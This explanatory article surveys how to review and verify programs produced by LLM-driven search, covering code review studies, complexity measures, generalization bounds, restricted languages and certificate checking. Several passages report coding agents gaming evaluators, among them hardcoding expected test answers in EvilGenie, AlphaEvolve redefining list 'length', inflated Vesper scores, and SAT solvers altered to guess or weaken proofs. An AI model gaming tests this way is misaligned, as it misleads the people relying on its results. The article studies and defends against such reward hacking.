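Comments need testing as well. In EoH's packing rule, the comment on one line describes a penalty on large bins, but the line adds 0.8 to the score of a bin with plenty of space left and only 0.3 to the score of any other, which favors roomier bins. The same model wrote the line and the comment, and the search never tested whether they agreed.

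If a simplified version passes these checks, engineers can use it in place of the original. It still needs its own held-out tests, but it has an author who can explain every line. If the reader's predictions keep failing, the reader does not yet know what the program does, and only tests can justify using it.

### Faults that readers find and tests miss

A test can reveal a fault only if some input triggers it and the evaluator detects it, but a reader can find a fault without either. In the cache-eviction experiment, the false memory declarations raised the scores and no test ran the code containing the double free, yet both faults were visible in the source code.

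Readers can also spot programs that only look general. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems along with most of the tests, and held back up to ten per problem. Some agents wrote the expected answers into their code. On problems with a clear specification, every such program failed at least one held-out test. But three programs by Anthropic's agent Claude Code passed every visible and held-out test without solving the problem in general. They relied on shortcuts that happened to work because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. A language model and then a person found the shortcuts by reading the code. A shortcut of this kind might solve small inputs properly and return 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right.

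Some exploits are obvious to anyone who reads the code. One of the 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reported that AlphaEvolve had created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. But these mathematicians rarely read the programs, which could run to more than 1,000 lines. They looked at the score chart, plots, and the mathematical objects the programs produced. This makes sense when the object is the goal, because someone can check an arrangement of spheres without knowing how a program found it. A packing rule has no final object to check, because its users need it to work on lists that don't exist yet.

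Reading a program is a poor way to measure its performance. No reader could tell from c12's table that it has a 2% advantage, or at what list length the advantage appears. Readers also miss faults that depend on facts outside the code, such as how a library treats an empty list or what sizes a warehouse will receive next year.

### How well people review code they believe a model wrote

There is little direct evidence on how reliably people find faults in code produced by automated search. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a language model. They varied the labels between participants, so any difference in behaviour came from the label.

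Participants looked longer at labelled code. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage, but the label made little difference on very short passages. Their eyes moved in jumps of the same length with or without the label, which suggests that they did not read in more detail, although many said they had been more thorough. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

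One interview participant said that when a person writes strangely complex code, there is probably a reason for it, but that the same code from a model just looks strange. That scepticism is right for c12, since the middle rows of its table have no purpose. Fourteen participants used the prompt printed in the label, either as a requirement to check the code against or as an explanation of the code. A reviewer of a searched program could use the evaluator the same way, as long as they remember what it leaves out.

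Help from a language model may not make people better at finding serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who worked with model-written reviews found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) will add evidence, but it is a registered report, a study plan that researchers submit for review before they collect the data. None of these studies used programs found by automated search.

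### Language models as reviewers

Yang and colleagues measured how many known bugs review agents find. They collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects that had each introduced a bug people later confirmed. They then asked agents to review the changes without telling them that anything was wrong. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%, so newer models will probably do better.

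The benchmark was designed so that human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change went in. Together, the human reviewers and the best agent caught 82.1%. The benchmark counts only known bugs, so it gives no false-alarm rate. On 800 further changes from two large company codebases, the agents' results fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the project.

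Most of the missed bugs were in files the agents had opened. Across the six strongest models, 95.6% of reviews opened the faulty file, but only 56.2% identified the bug. The agents mostly read and searched, and only 8% of their steps ran code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. The mislabelled line in EoH's rule could mislead an agent in the same way.

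### A checker inside the search

A language model can read every candidate in a search, which no person can do. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, used one to check candidates in their search system, Vesper. The system's task was to place 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a separate agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper doesn't use exploits as parents for new candidates.

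When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the candidates, the checker flagged about 8% of them in one setup and 17% in another. Without the checker, the highest scores exceeded 10 billion, while the best real packings reach about 2.636. The researchers removed these scores by ignoring everything above 3. This cutoff excludes no valid packing, because circles that don't overlap in a unit square have a total area of at most 1, which limits the sum of 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88.

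After this correction, the best score without the checker was 2.63599 in both setups. With the checker, it was 2.63599 in one and 2.63110 in the other. There were only two runs of each, but they show no benefit from the checker. The checker may help more on tasks where exploits earn believable scores, because no simple limit can remove those exploits.

Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged candidates were honest, and the share could be large. If 8% of candidates are exploits, and a checker flags 90% of exploits and 5% of honest candidates, about 39% of the flagged candidates are honest. If only 1% of candidates are exploits, that share rises to about 85%.

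Several studies give reason to expect false alarms when language models review code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often judge correct code as failing its requirements. In tests by Gabor and colleagues, most models made few errors as judges, but GPT-5 flagged a legitimate solution because it contained an adjustable parameter. Programs found by search often contain many tuned numbers, as c12's table shows, so a checker that flags such parameters could reject many good programs.

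How much a false alarm matters depends on where it occurs. During a search it usually costs one candidate among thousands, though a checker that keeps rejecting the same unusual idea could steer the search away from it. At the final review it costs an engineer's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, weigh these costs for OpenAI's code reviewer. If a comment is correct with probability p, its expected value is

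p × (cost of the bug) − (cost of checking the comment) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

Some code-review tools are tuned to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. That suits a company with thousands of changes a day. An engineer who has to approve one program from a search has time to investigate every suspicion, so a more sensitive tool makes sense.

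Checkers also miss exploits. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that models tended to dismiss degenerate code as poor engineering, while successful detections usually quoted the exact lines at fault. A reviewer's instructions should therefore ask for those lines and, where possible, an input on which the program goes wrong. Running that input takes seconds and shows whether the program fails on it.

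### Errors that the reviewer shares with the generator

A reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. Trębacz and colleagues use the same underlying model to write and review code, and their reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in that model's code than in code written by people. Shared blind spots could explain this, but the model's bugs may also be harder to find. In Vesper, the checker flagged nothing when GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini both wrote and checked the candidates. There was probably no cheating to flag, since the model's scores stayed within the possible range even in runs without the checker.

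Switching to a different model helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time (reported in Song, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026). Chance alone would give 33% if each question had three wrong options. More accurate models also made more similar errors.

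Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. One review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

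Several models can all miss the same bug when recognizing it requires knowledge of the field. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests with five short functions, each containing one planted bug. Claude found textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step too early, every time. For bugs that could be recognized only with knowledge of the field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, including with a panel of four models from three families. All five reviews of a function that used the wrong interpolation method criticized something else and described the calculation as correct. Before any model reviews a program found by search, someone who knows the field may therefore need to write down what the program must do.

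A reviewer that edits the code can also make it worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that Codex benefited from reviewing its own drafts but Claude did not, and that some reviews replaced correct logic with a version that failed hidden tests. Engineers should therefore rerun the evaluator and the held-out tests on any edited program.

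## Size and complexity: what makes a program harder to check

c12 is longer than c14, has more branches and contains more numbers, yet a reader can predict what c12 will do and cannot predict c14. Engineers with many programs to check would like a quick way to tell which ones need the most attention. The standard measures of size and complexity are cheap to compute, but each leaves out something that makes code hard to check.

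### What the standard measures count

Lines of code are the simplest measure of a program's size. They give a rough idea of how long a program takes to read, but one line may hold a single comparison or an entire formula. A call to a library also takes one line, however much code the library runs.

Cyclomatic complexity measures branching by counting the independent paths through a program, which for ordinary code equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. c12's table contains ten decisions, so its complexity is 11. But the measure does not depend on how the decisions combine. c12 checks its conditions in a chain and stops at the first one that holds, so there are 11 routes through the table. Ten separate conditions checked in sequence would also have a complexity of 11, but each could go either way regardless of the others, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes.

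c14 has no "if" statements, so its complexity is 1. Its second line does treat a perfect fit differently from every other bin, but it does so through array arithmetic, which the measure doesn't count as a decision.

Another measure is the number of tuned constants, meaning numbers the search could have set differently. Each one gives the search another way to fit its instances, and a reader can rarely tell why a constant is 0.97 and not 0.96. c12 has 21 tuned constants, of which ten are thresholds and eleven are scores. But a raw count gives them equal weight, even though nearly half of them have no effect on any packing.

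None of these measures detects hidden state, stored information that affects a decision but isn't part of the current input. The Breakout policy, for example, counts the steps since it last scored, so the same screen can lead to different moves. Twenty stored yes-or-no values can combine in about a million ways, and a test that starts from a fresh state each time will reach few of them.

| Measure | c12 | c14 |
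|---|---|---|
| Length | about 25 lines | three lines of arithmetic |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 11 | 1 |
| Tuned constants | 21 | none, apart from small exponents |
| What a bin's score depends on | the item and that bin | the item, that bin and the bin before it in the list |

By the first three measures, c14 is much the simpler program. Only the last row hints at why it defeated its readers.

### Coupling

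That last row describes coupling, the degree to which one part of a program cannot be understood or changed without the others. Weng argues in *Learning Beyond Gradients* that coupling, rather than length, limits how complex a policy a coding agent can maintain. The difficulty depends on how many states, rules, tests, feedback signals and past constraints the agent has to consider together when it makes a change. A 500-line policy with clear modules, good tests and useful logs may therefore be easier and safer to change than an 80-line policy in which every line affects every other.

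Suppose the 500 lines form 25 modules of 20 lines each. Someone who changes one line has to consider the 19 others in its module and whatever the module passes to the rest of the program. In the 80-line policy, they have to consider all 79 other lines. The advantage disappears if the modules aren't really separate, for instance because several change the same variable.

One of Weng's own results shows that even very plain code can contain hidden coupling. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an unattended run scored 400 points with a route of 86 short action sequences that mostly ignored what was on the screen. The list is easy to read, but each sequence works only if the earlier ones left the player in the right place, so changing the tenth could ruin the remaining 76.

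Weng presents these ideas as working hypotheses based on experience, and doesn't measure coupling. They concern an agent maintaining a program, while a reviewer may only want to understand it. Still, both have to work out what else a line affects, so the argument probably applies to reviewers too. A reviewer can roughly gauge coupling by changing one thing and seeing how far the effects spread. Changing c12's threshold from 21 to 25 directly affects only placements that leave between 21 and 25 units free. In c14, swapping two bins in the list can change the scores of both and of the bins that follow them.

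### How much code people can follow

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what small models would output, and then what they would output if the input changed slightly. People took longer and made more mistakes as the number of operations the model performed on the input rose. They were right about 77% of the time for decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, 64% for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, and 60% for small neural networks. Guessing would have given about 50%.

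The number of operations a program performs depends on its input. In one decision tree, one input took 17 operations and another took 32. A program can therefore be easy to follow on typical inputs but hard to follow on the unusual ones that worry a reviewer.

More complexity doesn't always lead to more mistakes. Slack and colleagues cite six experiments, with 900 people in total, in which more complex sets of rules slowed readers down but had no significant effect on their accuracy. A reader with enough time may still be accurate, at least with small models.

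c14 is harder to check than c12 because its reader has to keep calculating, while a reader of c12 soon notices a pattern and can stop tracing. Counting operations still wouldn't show this difference, since to score one bin, c12 makes up to ten comparisons and c14 does about a dozen arithmetic operations.

Measures of the code itself have an even weaker link to understanding. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers compared 121 measures with how well professional developers understood code, and concluded that none accurately reflected their understanding. Researchers using different statistical methods found a small but significant link. In a programming exam, cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth were related to how well students traced code, but a study of graduate students doing maintenance tasks found no relationship.

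*Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023) found that two complexity measures correlated moderately with how hard developers thought the code was. These measures can help flag code that may be hard to read, but low scores are not enough reason for approving a program, because people can misunderstand code they find easy.

The people who ran the search may also be too optimistic about how readable its results are. Cheng and colleagues report that they easily understood the solutions in all ten of their case studies, partly because the evolved code was usually a small piece of core logic. They didn't test their understanding by predicting what the code would decide on new inputs. They leave open how to keep code readable when a search changes several components at once.

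### Review speed and the size of a change

Most research on code review concerns changes to existing software. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites one study in which larger changes had worse results on every measure of effective review, and another in which reviewers were more effective on smaller changes. It also quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large. These limits are based more on experience than measurement, and the paper notes that little numerical guidance exists.

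Reviewers miss many bugs even in ordinary projects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla's software in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that reviewers approved. Reviewers can often comment on naming or layout by reading only the lines in front of them, but to find a functional bug they must understand the whole change.

Fast reviews are a warning sign too. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes research in which files later found to be defective had received faster reviews, with fewer participants, than other files. This doesn't prove that slower reviews would have caught the defects, since the files may have differed in other ways.

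Careful reading can be very effective. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes a study of an IBM system in which formal inspection found 38 defects per 1,000 lines, or 82% of all the defects found, while unit tests found 8 per 1,000. In another study it cites, the reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found, and changes to the review process made almost no difference. Finding a reviewer who knows packing may therefore help more in checking a packing rule than adding a step to the review process.

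*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) tested whether dividing a change into coherent pieces makes it easier to review. The 28 developers reported fewer false positives when the change was divided, but they didn't find more defects or understand the reasons for the change any better. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Simplifying a program removes some of the logic a reviewer has to understand, which dividing it does not do. This matters more for a program found by search than for an ordinary change, because all of the evolved code may be new.

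### The statistical case for short programs

A short program is easier to read than a long one, and a perfect record on a set of examples is stronger evidence that it is right. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function that turns 4 into (2, 2), 12 into (2, 2, 3) and 30 into (2, 3, 5). One program could store these answers and those for five other numbers, but it would fail on 9, which is not one of the eight. Another program could divide out each prime factor in a loop of about ten lines, and would work for every whole number above zero. The stored list grows with every example while the loop stays the same length, so a short program that fits many examples is unlikely to have stored them.

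We can put a number on this. Fix a way of writing programs as strings of bits before seeing any data. If a program is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs, the chance that it gets n independent samples all right is less than e^(−εn). At most 2ᴸ programs have a length of L bits, so the chance that any of them is this bad and still has a perfect record is at most 2ᴸe^(−εn). Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives

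ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the true error rate of an L-bit program with a perfect record is no higher than this.

| Program length | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 bits | 70% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 bits | no useful limit | 69% | 7% |

As plain text, 1,000 bits is about 125 characters, and c12 takes up several thousand bits. The figures are upper limits. A 10,000-bit program that passes 10,000 samples may be excellent, but passing them is not enough to show that it is.

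The bound covers every program of a given length at once, so it holds even if a search used the samples thousands of times. Fresh samples, which the search has not used, are far better when engineers have them. By the rule of three, a program that passes 10,000 fresh samples is wrong on fewer than about 0.03% of inputs, whether it has ten lines or 10,000. Length matters statistically when the only evidence comes from data the search has already used.

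Evolved heuristics often break the bound's assumptions, which are that every answer is either right or wrong and that the program makes no errors. A packing rule, for example, produces packings that are better or worse rather than right or wrong. A version of the bound for average scores between 0 and 1 uses the formula √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) instead, which gives a margin of 0.19 for a program of L = 1,000 bits tested on n = 10,000 samples.

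The samples must also be independent and resemble the inputs the program will receive in use. FunSearch evolved c12 on 20 lists and, according to Herrmann and Pallez, c14 on five. Even if each packing were simply right or wrong, 20 samples would put the limit on the error rate below 100% only for programs of up to 24 bits, or three characters of text.

The rule that the encoding must come before the data is also easy to break. Once someone has worked out c12's two rules, they can describe any rule of that form by its two thresholds, in about 15 bits. But they chose that description because of what the search found, so they can't use 15 bits as the length of c12. The same applies to a library function that someone adds during the search because it helps.

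Constants can take up more bits than they appear to. Each decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so twenty constants with 15 digits each add about 1,000 bits to a program. If two digits per constant would work just as well, the extra digits let the search fit chance patterns in the data.

### Short rules from few examples

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, studied how well short programs generalize. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing the program with the fewest errors on the data. The researchers showed a language model 100 labelled examples of an unknown rule, such as whether a 100-digit number is prime. The model wrote up to five programs, and the researchers used another 100 examples to choose which one to keep. GPT-5-Thinking, which could run code as it worked, wrote programs that were perfect on 10,000 new examples in 10 of 13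 tasks.

They also trained a small neural network on 100,000 examples of a rule that depends on whether a hidden set of ten positions contains an odd number of 1s. For inputs of 100 digits, the network got every training example right but only 50.7% of new ones, about the same as guessing. A short program can express this rule, and if a program that short also got every training example right, the researchers' version of the bound would guarantee that it was right on at least 99.5% of new ones.

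The researchers give another guarantee for the choice between programs. If one of k proposed programs has an error rate of at most ε, and m validation examples decide the winner, then with probability of about 1 − δ the winner's error rate is at most

ε + 2√(ln(4k/δ)/(2m)).

Program length doesn't appear in this bound because the model never used the validation examples to write its programs. With five proposals and 100 examples, the added term is 35 percentage points, and the actual results were much better than the bound guarantees. The bound doesn't apply to an evolutionary search that feeds scores back into its prompts, which needs either fresh data or the looser bound based on length.

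Most of these tasks have a short, exact rule to find, but packing lists and robot control may not. Singhal and colleagues also expect their method to work less well when the right program is longer or less like what the model has seen.

### What a search does to size

Searches often make programs longer. In the 59 mathematics runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded in EvoTrace, the best program typically had 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numeric constants. A reviewer who checked only the length of these programs would miss the faster growth in constants. In the 62 runs on programming contests, the numbers of lines and constants stayed about the same, probably because those runs started from large programs.

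Adjusting constants was the most common kind of edit, but not the most likely to raise the score. Edits that brought in an outside library had 3.58 times the odds of an improvement, and changes to a program's overall structure had 1.55 times the odds. About 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Such a line may be in the final program only because the search happened to stop while it was present.

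To see how much of the gain came from tuning constants alone, researchers took 36 programs from the middle of mathematics runs and kept their structure fixed. An automatic tuner adjusted about six constants in each, using only 24 evaluations. It improved 22 of the programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. The tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run in 13 of 15 comparisons. On one geometry problem it scored 0.886, while the full run of 100 iterations reached only 0.521.

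If the final program is hard to follow, reviewers can go back to an earlier one with a clearer structure and tune its constants. But tuning can make a program worse on new inputs, as it did with c12, so the tuned version needs its own held-out tests.

Added complexity may sometimes be useful. *Code Evolution Graphs* (2025) found that code tended to grow during searches with a language model, and that more complex programs scored higher on online bin packing. Those scores came from the search itself, where later programs tend to be both longer and better, so the correlation doesn't show that complexity caused the improvement. By contrast, *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) found that overlong code could stall a search for new selection methods, and that limiting code length improved both the search and the readability of the resulting programs.

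Dong and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on growth and success. Their "discovery agent" has to recover a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. It reveals the examples in stages, from easy to hard. The researchers tracked how the complexity of the best program changed between stages in 115 runs, then tested the final programs on held-out examples.

| Change in complexity | Runs | Share that passed all held-out tests |
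|---|---|---|
| Fell steadily | 18 | 94.4% |
| Stayed about the same | 37 | 83.8% |
| Rose, then fell | 18 | 66.7% |
| Rose steadily | 34 | 26.5% |

Of the 42 runs that failed, 36 ended with a program that passed every visible example. Those programs averaged 834 characters, compared with 250 for programs from successful runs.

Hard tasks could explain part of this, since they may need longer programs and also cause more failures. Dong and colleagues therefore estimated each task's difficulty from the results of other methods. In a larger set of runs, those that kept simplifying succeeded 21 percentage points more often than expected for tasks of that difficulty, and those that kept growing succeeded 23 points less often.

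The system also subtracts a penalty for complexity from each program's score, and its prompts ask for the simplest change that could work. Growth despite this pressure may be a worse sign than growth in a search that ignores size. In a more direct test, the researchers removed the instruction to try simple changes first, and the average success rate fell from 58.6% to 53.8%. So a preference for simplicity seems to help, but much less than the table alone might suggest.

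### Simplifying and testing again

Engineers can also simplify a program after the search, before anyone reviews it closely. Merging the six rows of c12's table that never win cuts its constants from 21 to 11 and doesn't change any packing within its range. The two-rule version has only two constants, but it packs some lists differently, so it needs new performance tests.

When a simplification should leave a program's behavior unchanged, engineers can easily check it by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs (differential testing). They can generate as many inputs as they like without using up the held-out set. If the versions agree on 30,000 random inputs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they differ on fewer than about 0.01% of inputs generated the same way.

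Simplification is most likely to remove code that handles rare cases, so random inputs aren't enough for comparing the simplified program with the original. The comparison should also include the edges of the stated range and every input that has caused a failure before. It should cover stored state too, since two versions of a policy can make the same first move in every case and still differ after a hundred steps.

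Rounding constants also simplifies a program. If it makes the same decisions with 0.97 as with 0.9714285, using 0.97 saves the reader from wondering whether the extra digits matter. Coding agents can do much of this routine work. Weng had Codex simplify its code and rerun earlier tests in each round, and warns that a system that only adds rules will eventually become too complex for the agent to maintain.

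Some simplifications slightly reduce performance. Whether a rule that people can predict is worth using 0.1% more bins depends on how much a bin costs and how bad unexpected behavior would be.

A search could reward simplicity directly, as Dong and colleagues' does, but any measure of simplicity it rewards becomes part of the evaluator and has its own gaps. A penalty on length would favour c14 over c12, but it could also favour long formulas on a single line, calls to large libraries, or programs without safety checks. Simplifying the program after the search avoids this problem because engineers can inspect each part they remove.

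## Restricting or proving the program so that less needs review

Simplifying a program reduces the amount of code reviewers must read. Engineers can reduce it further by limiting what the search may write, checking every answer the program gives, or proving that the program has a certain property. Each method guarantees only the properties that someone has stated.

### Limiting what the search can write

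In the cache-eviction experiment, the evolved rules declared less memory than they used, changed counters they should only have read, and in one case freed memory twice. All of these faults came from code that managed stored data or interacted directly with the simulator. Dwivedula and colleagues therefore built Vulcan, a framework in which the language model writes neither kind of code.

In Vulcan, the model writes a single decision function. For cache eviction, this function scores each stored object, and fixed code discards the object with the lowest score. For a task such as choosing how many servers to run, it returns one number. The function is stateless, so it keeps nothing between calls. Because many good rules depend on past events, Vulcan supplies components called listeners, which track running averages, percentiles and similar statistics. The model can choose which listeners to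 use but cannot change them.

The model has to write the function in Anvil, a small language based on C++ that has numbers, arithmetic, conditions and loops of limited length. Each omission from the language rules out a type of failure.

| What Anvil leaves out | Failure this prevents |
|---|---|
| Pointers and arrays | Using memory that belongs to something else, or freeing it twice |
| Requesting memory and keeping data between calls | Memory use that grows without limit |
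| Recursion and unbounded loops | Running forever |

The Anvil compiler rejects any candidate that uses a forbidden feature, and compiling takes less than a second. The guarantees therefore cover every candidate and every input, even those that no one reads or tests. For example, the model cannot write a double free in Anvil.

The guarantees still depend on code outside the language. Vulcan's library, which includes the listeners, has about 3,500 lines, and the compiler is about the same size. A memory error in a listener could affect every rule that uses it. But developers need to review this code only once. For each new task, they write a template of 62 to 104 lines that defines what the function can read and how its output is used. One 74-line template covered 32 separate searches for cache rules.

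A program that is guaranteed to finish may still take too long to be useful. Three nested loops of a million steps each would finish eventually, but at a billion steps per second they would take more than 30 years. Vulcan relies on a time limit in the evaluator to remove slow rules. Even so, its final cache rules took on average 13.4 times as long to run as the simple rule that discards the oldest object.

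### What the restrictions cost

Cloud companies rent out spare machines for as little as an eleventh of the usual price, but can take them back at any time. A scheduler must decide when a job with a deadline should risk using one. Dwivedula and colleagues scored candidate schedulers on 5% of 21,600 simulated jobs and tested the final one on all of them. It saved an average of $7.12 per job compared with a simple greedy rule. That is nearly 4.9 times the savings of Uniform Progress, the best hand-designed rule, and 1.7 times those of an unrestricted search with the same budget. The first ratio is this high partly because Uniform Progress saved only about $1.45 per job and did worse than the greedy rule on 52% of the jobs.

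In a harder version of the task, where the scheduler also chose where to run each job, Vulcan saved about 7% less than the unrestricted search. The researchers describe only one search of each kind for each task, so the results can't establish which approach finds better schedulers, but they do show that a tightly restricted search can still find good ones.

The results for caches were more mixed. On one recording of Twitter traffic, a cache using Vulcan's rule lacked the requested object 35.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% and 72.5% for two strong hand-designed rules. The paper's headline claim that Vulcan can halve the miss rate comes from this result. But across 32 combinations of traffic and cache settings, Vulcan's rules beat all nine hand-designed rules only twice, and ranked in the top three 13 times.

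Restricting a search too much leaves it with nothing useful to find. In another experiment, a familiar rule picked eight objects that the cache might discard, and the evolved function chose only among those eight. None of the evolved functions had safety faults. When the familiar rule was to discard whatever had gone unused the longest, the best evolved version reduced misses by 0.05% to 7.76%, depending on the traffic, compared with 0.04% to 7.53% for the familiar rule alone.

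Vulcan's scoring functions judge each option separately. Of the two bin-packing rules, c12 fits this format because its score for a bin depends only on the item and that bin. c14 does not, because its last line subtracts the score of the neighbouring bin. The restriction would have excluded that line, which made c14 so hard to predict, and probably wouldn't have made the packing much worse, since Herrmann and Pallez's two-threshold rule packs about as well without it. But c12 could satisfy every guarantee in Anvil and still use twice as many bins as necessary for a batch of items of size 68.

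### Rejecting unsafe programs in the Linux kernel

Engineers can use an existing language that comes with a strict checker instead of designing a new one. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can run small add-on programs in a format called eBPF. It runs one only if a verifier can first establish, by examining the code, that the program will finish and use memory safely.

*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes PolicySmith, a search system that preceded Vulcan and used this verifier. A language model wrote rules for congestion control, which limits how much data a sender can have in transit to avoid overloading the network. A bug in kernel code can crash the whole machine, so the researchers needed to reject unsafe rules before running them.

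Of 100 candidates, 63 passed the verifier at the first attempt, and another 19 passed after the model received the error messages. The most common faults were decimal arithmetic, which kernel code may not use, and division without a check for zero. The researchers then ran the accepted rules on an emulated network link. The rules used between 23% and 98% of the link's capacity, and their average queuing delay ranged from 2 to 40 milliseconds. Passing the verifier therefore did not indicate that a rule would work well.

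### Checking each answer instead of the program

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In the circle-packing task, for example, a checker only has to confirm that all 26 circles lie inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap. An arrangement that passes this check in exact arithmetic, where rounding can't hide a tiny overlap, is valid no matter what program produced it. Showing that no better arrangement exists would take a separate proof.

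A short program can check that one of c12's packings is valid too. Sometimes it can also show that a packing is close to the best possible. If the items have a total size of 60,000 and bins hold 150, any packing needs at least 400 bins, so one that uses 410 is at most 2.5% above the optimum. In online packing, however, the check comes only after the items are in their bins. Checking answers is most useful when someone can reject a bad answer and try another method.

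SAT solvers show how far this approach can go. A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can be true or false and determines whether any choice of values makes the formula true. Engineers use these solvers to look for errors in chips and software. If the solver finds values that work, a checker can substitute them into the formula. If it reports that none exist, it has to supply a proof.

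For example, a formula might require all four of these statements to be true:

- *a* or *b*
- *a* or not *b*
- not *a* or *b*
- not *a* or not *b*

The first two together imply that *a* is true, and the last two imply that it is false, so no values work. Proofs for real problems can be enormous, but solvers write them in a standard format called DRAT, and a separate program checks each step.

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) relied on such checks in SATLUTION, a system in which coding agents rewrite entire SAT solvers. The agents started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, each with many files and thousands of lines of code. Every new version had to compile and pass 115 easy tests. It then had to solve problems with known answers, and the system checked every set of values and every proof that the solver produced.

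Over 70 rounds, four versions gave invalid results or proofs, and 11 crashed on some problems. No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition problems. The search had not used the problems from the 2025 competition. The three best evolved solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of them, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same hardware.

The search added more than 10,000 lines of code, and the researchers say they had only limited knowledge of how the solvers worked inside, so reviewing all of it would have been a huge job. The checks gave them good evidence, without that review, that the answers were correct, but only for the problems they checked. To be as sure of an answer to a new problem, a user has to check that answer too. The certificate (the values or the proof) also doesn't protect against a solver that crashes or never finishes.

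The agents still needed rules. In an early trial of 20 rounds without them, seven versions failed and eight performed much worse. Some changes made a solver stop early and guess that a formula could be satisfied, while others weakened the code that writes proofs. Checking the certificates exposed these shortcuts. The researchers also kept the competition's scoring formula out of the feedback for the first 33 rounds, so that the agents would not write odd optimizations to suit it.

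*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes a system that uses the same two kinds of check and rejects a solver if even one of its answers fails. But a program has to be able to produce certificates, which can be difficult. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), a coding agent wrote a related kind of solver from scratch. On one type of problem, it solved nearly as many as the leading solvers did. Producing proofs was the hardest part. It took significant human guidance and still failed on some problems.

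Many heuristics have no useful certificate. When c12 places an item, it cannot output a proof that it chose the best bin, because which bin is best depends on items that have not arrived.

### Proving short routines and small policies

A proof about a program can cover every input in advance. Researchers first did this for very short programs. In 1987, Massalin described a "superoptimizer" that searched for the shortest sequence of machine instructions to do a given job. It relied mainly on tests to reject incorrect sequences. Later superoptimizers often used a solver to look for any input on which the new sequence and the original gave different outputs. If the solver proves there is none, the two are equivalent.

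Sometimes a computer can test a program on every possible input. If the input is one 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possible values, and testing them all takes a few seconds at a billion tests per second. Two such numbers have about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take almost 600 years to test at the same rate. A solver can often handle cases this large because it can rule out many inputs at once.

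In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev used reinforcement learning to find faster routines for sorting a few numbers, and some of them went into a widely used C++ library. A sorting routine that only compares and moves numbers is unusually easy to check, because its behaviour depends only on the order of the numbers, not their values. Five numbers can come in 541 different orders, counting ties, so such a routine will sort any five numbers if it sorts all 541 orders correctly.

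Engineers can check part of c12 in the same way. With whole-number sizes from 20 to 100, there are 7,371 combinations of an item and a bin with room for it. A short loop over these can confirm that c12 scores a bin below an empty one whenever the placement would leave 8 to 21 units free. Since an empty bin is always available, this proves that c12 never leaves such a gap, however long the list. It does not prove that avoiding these gaps is a good strategy.

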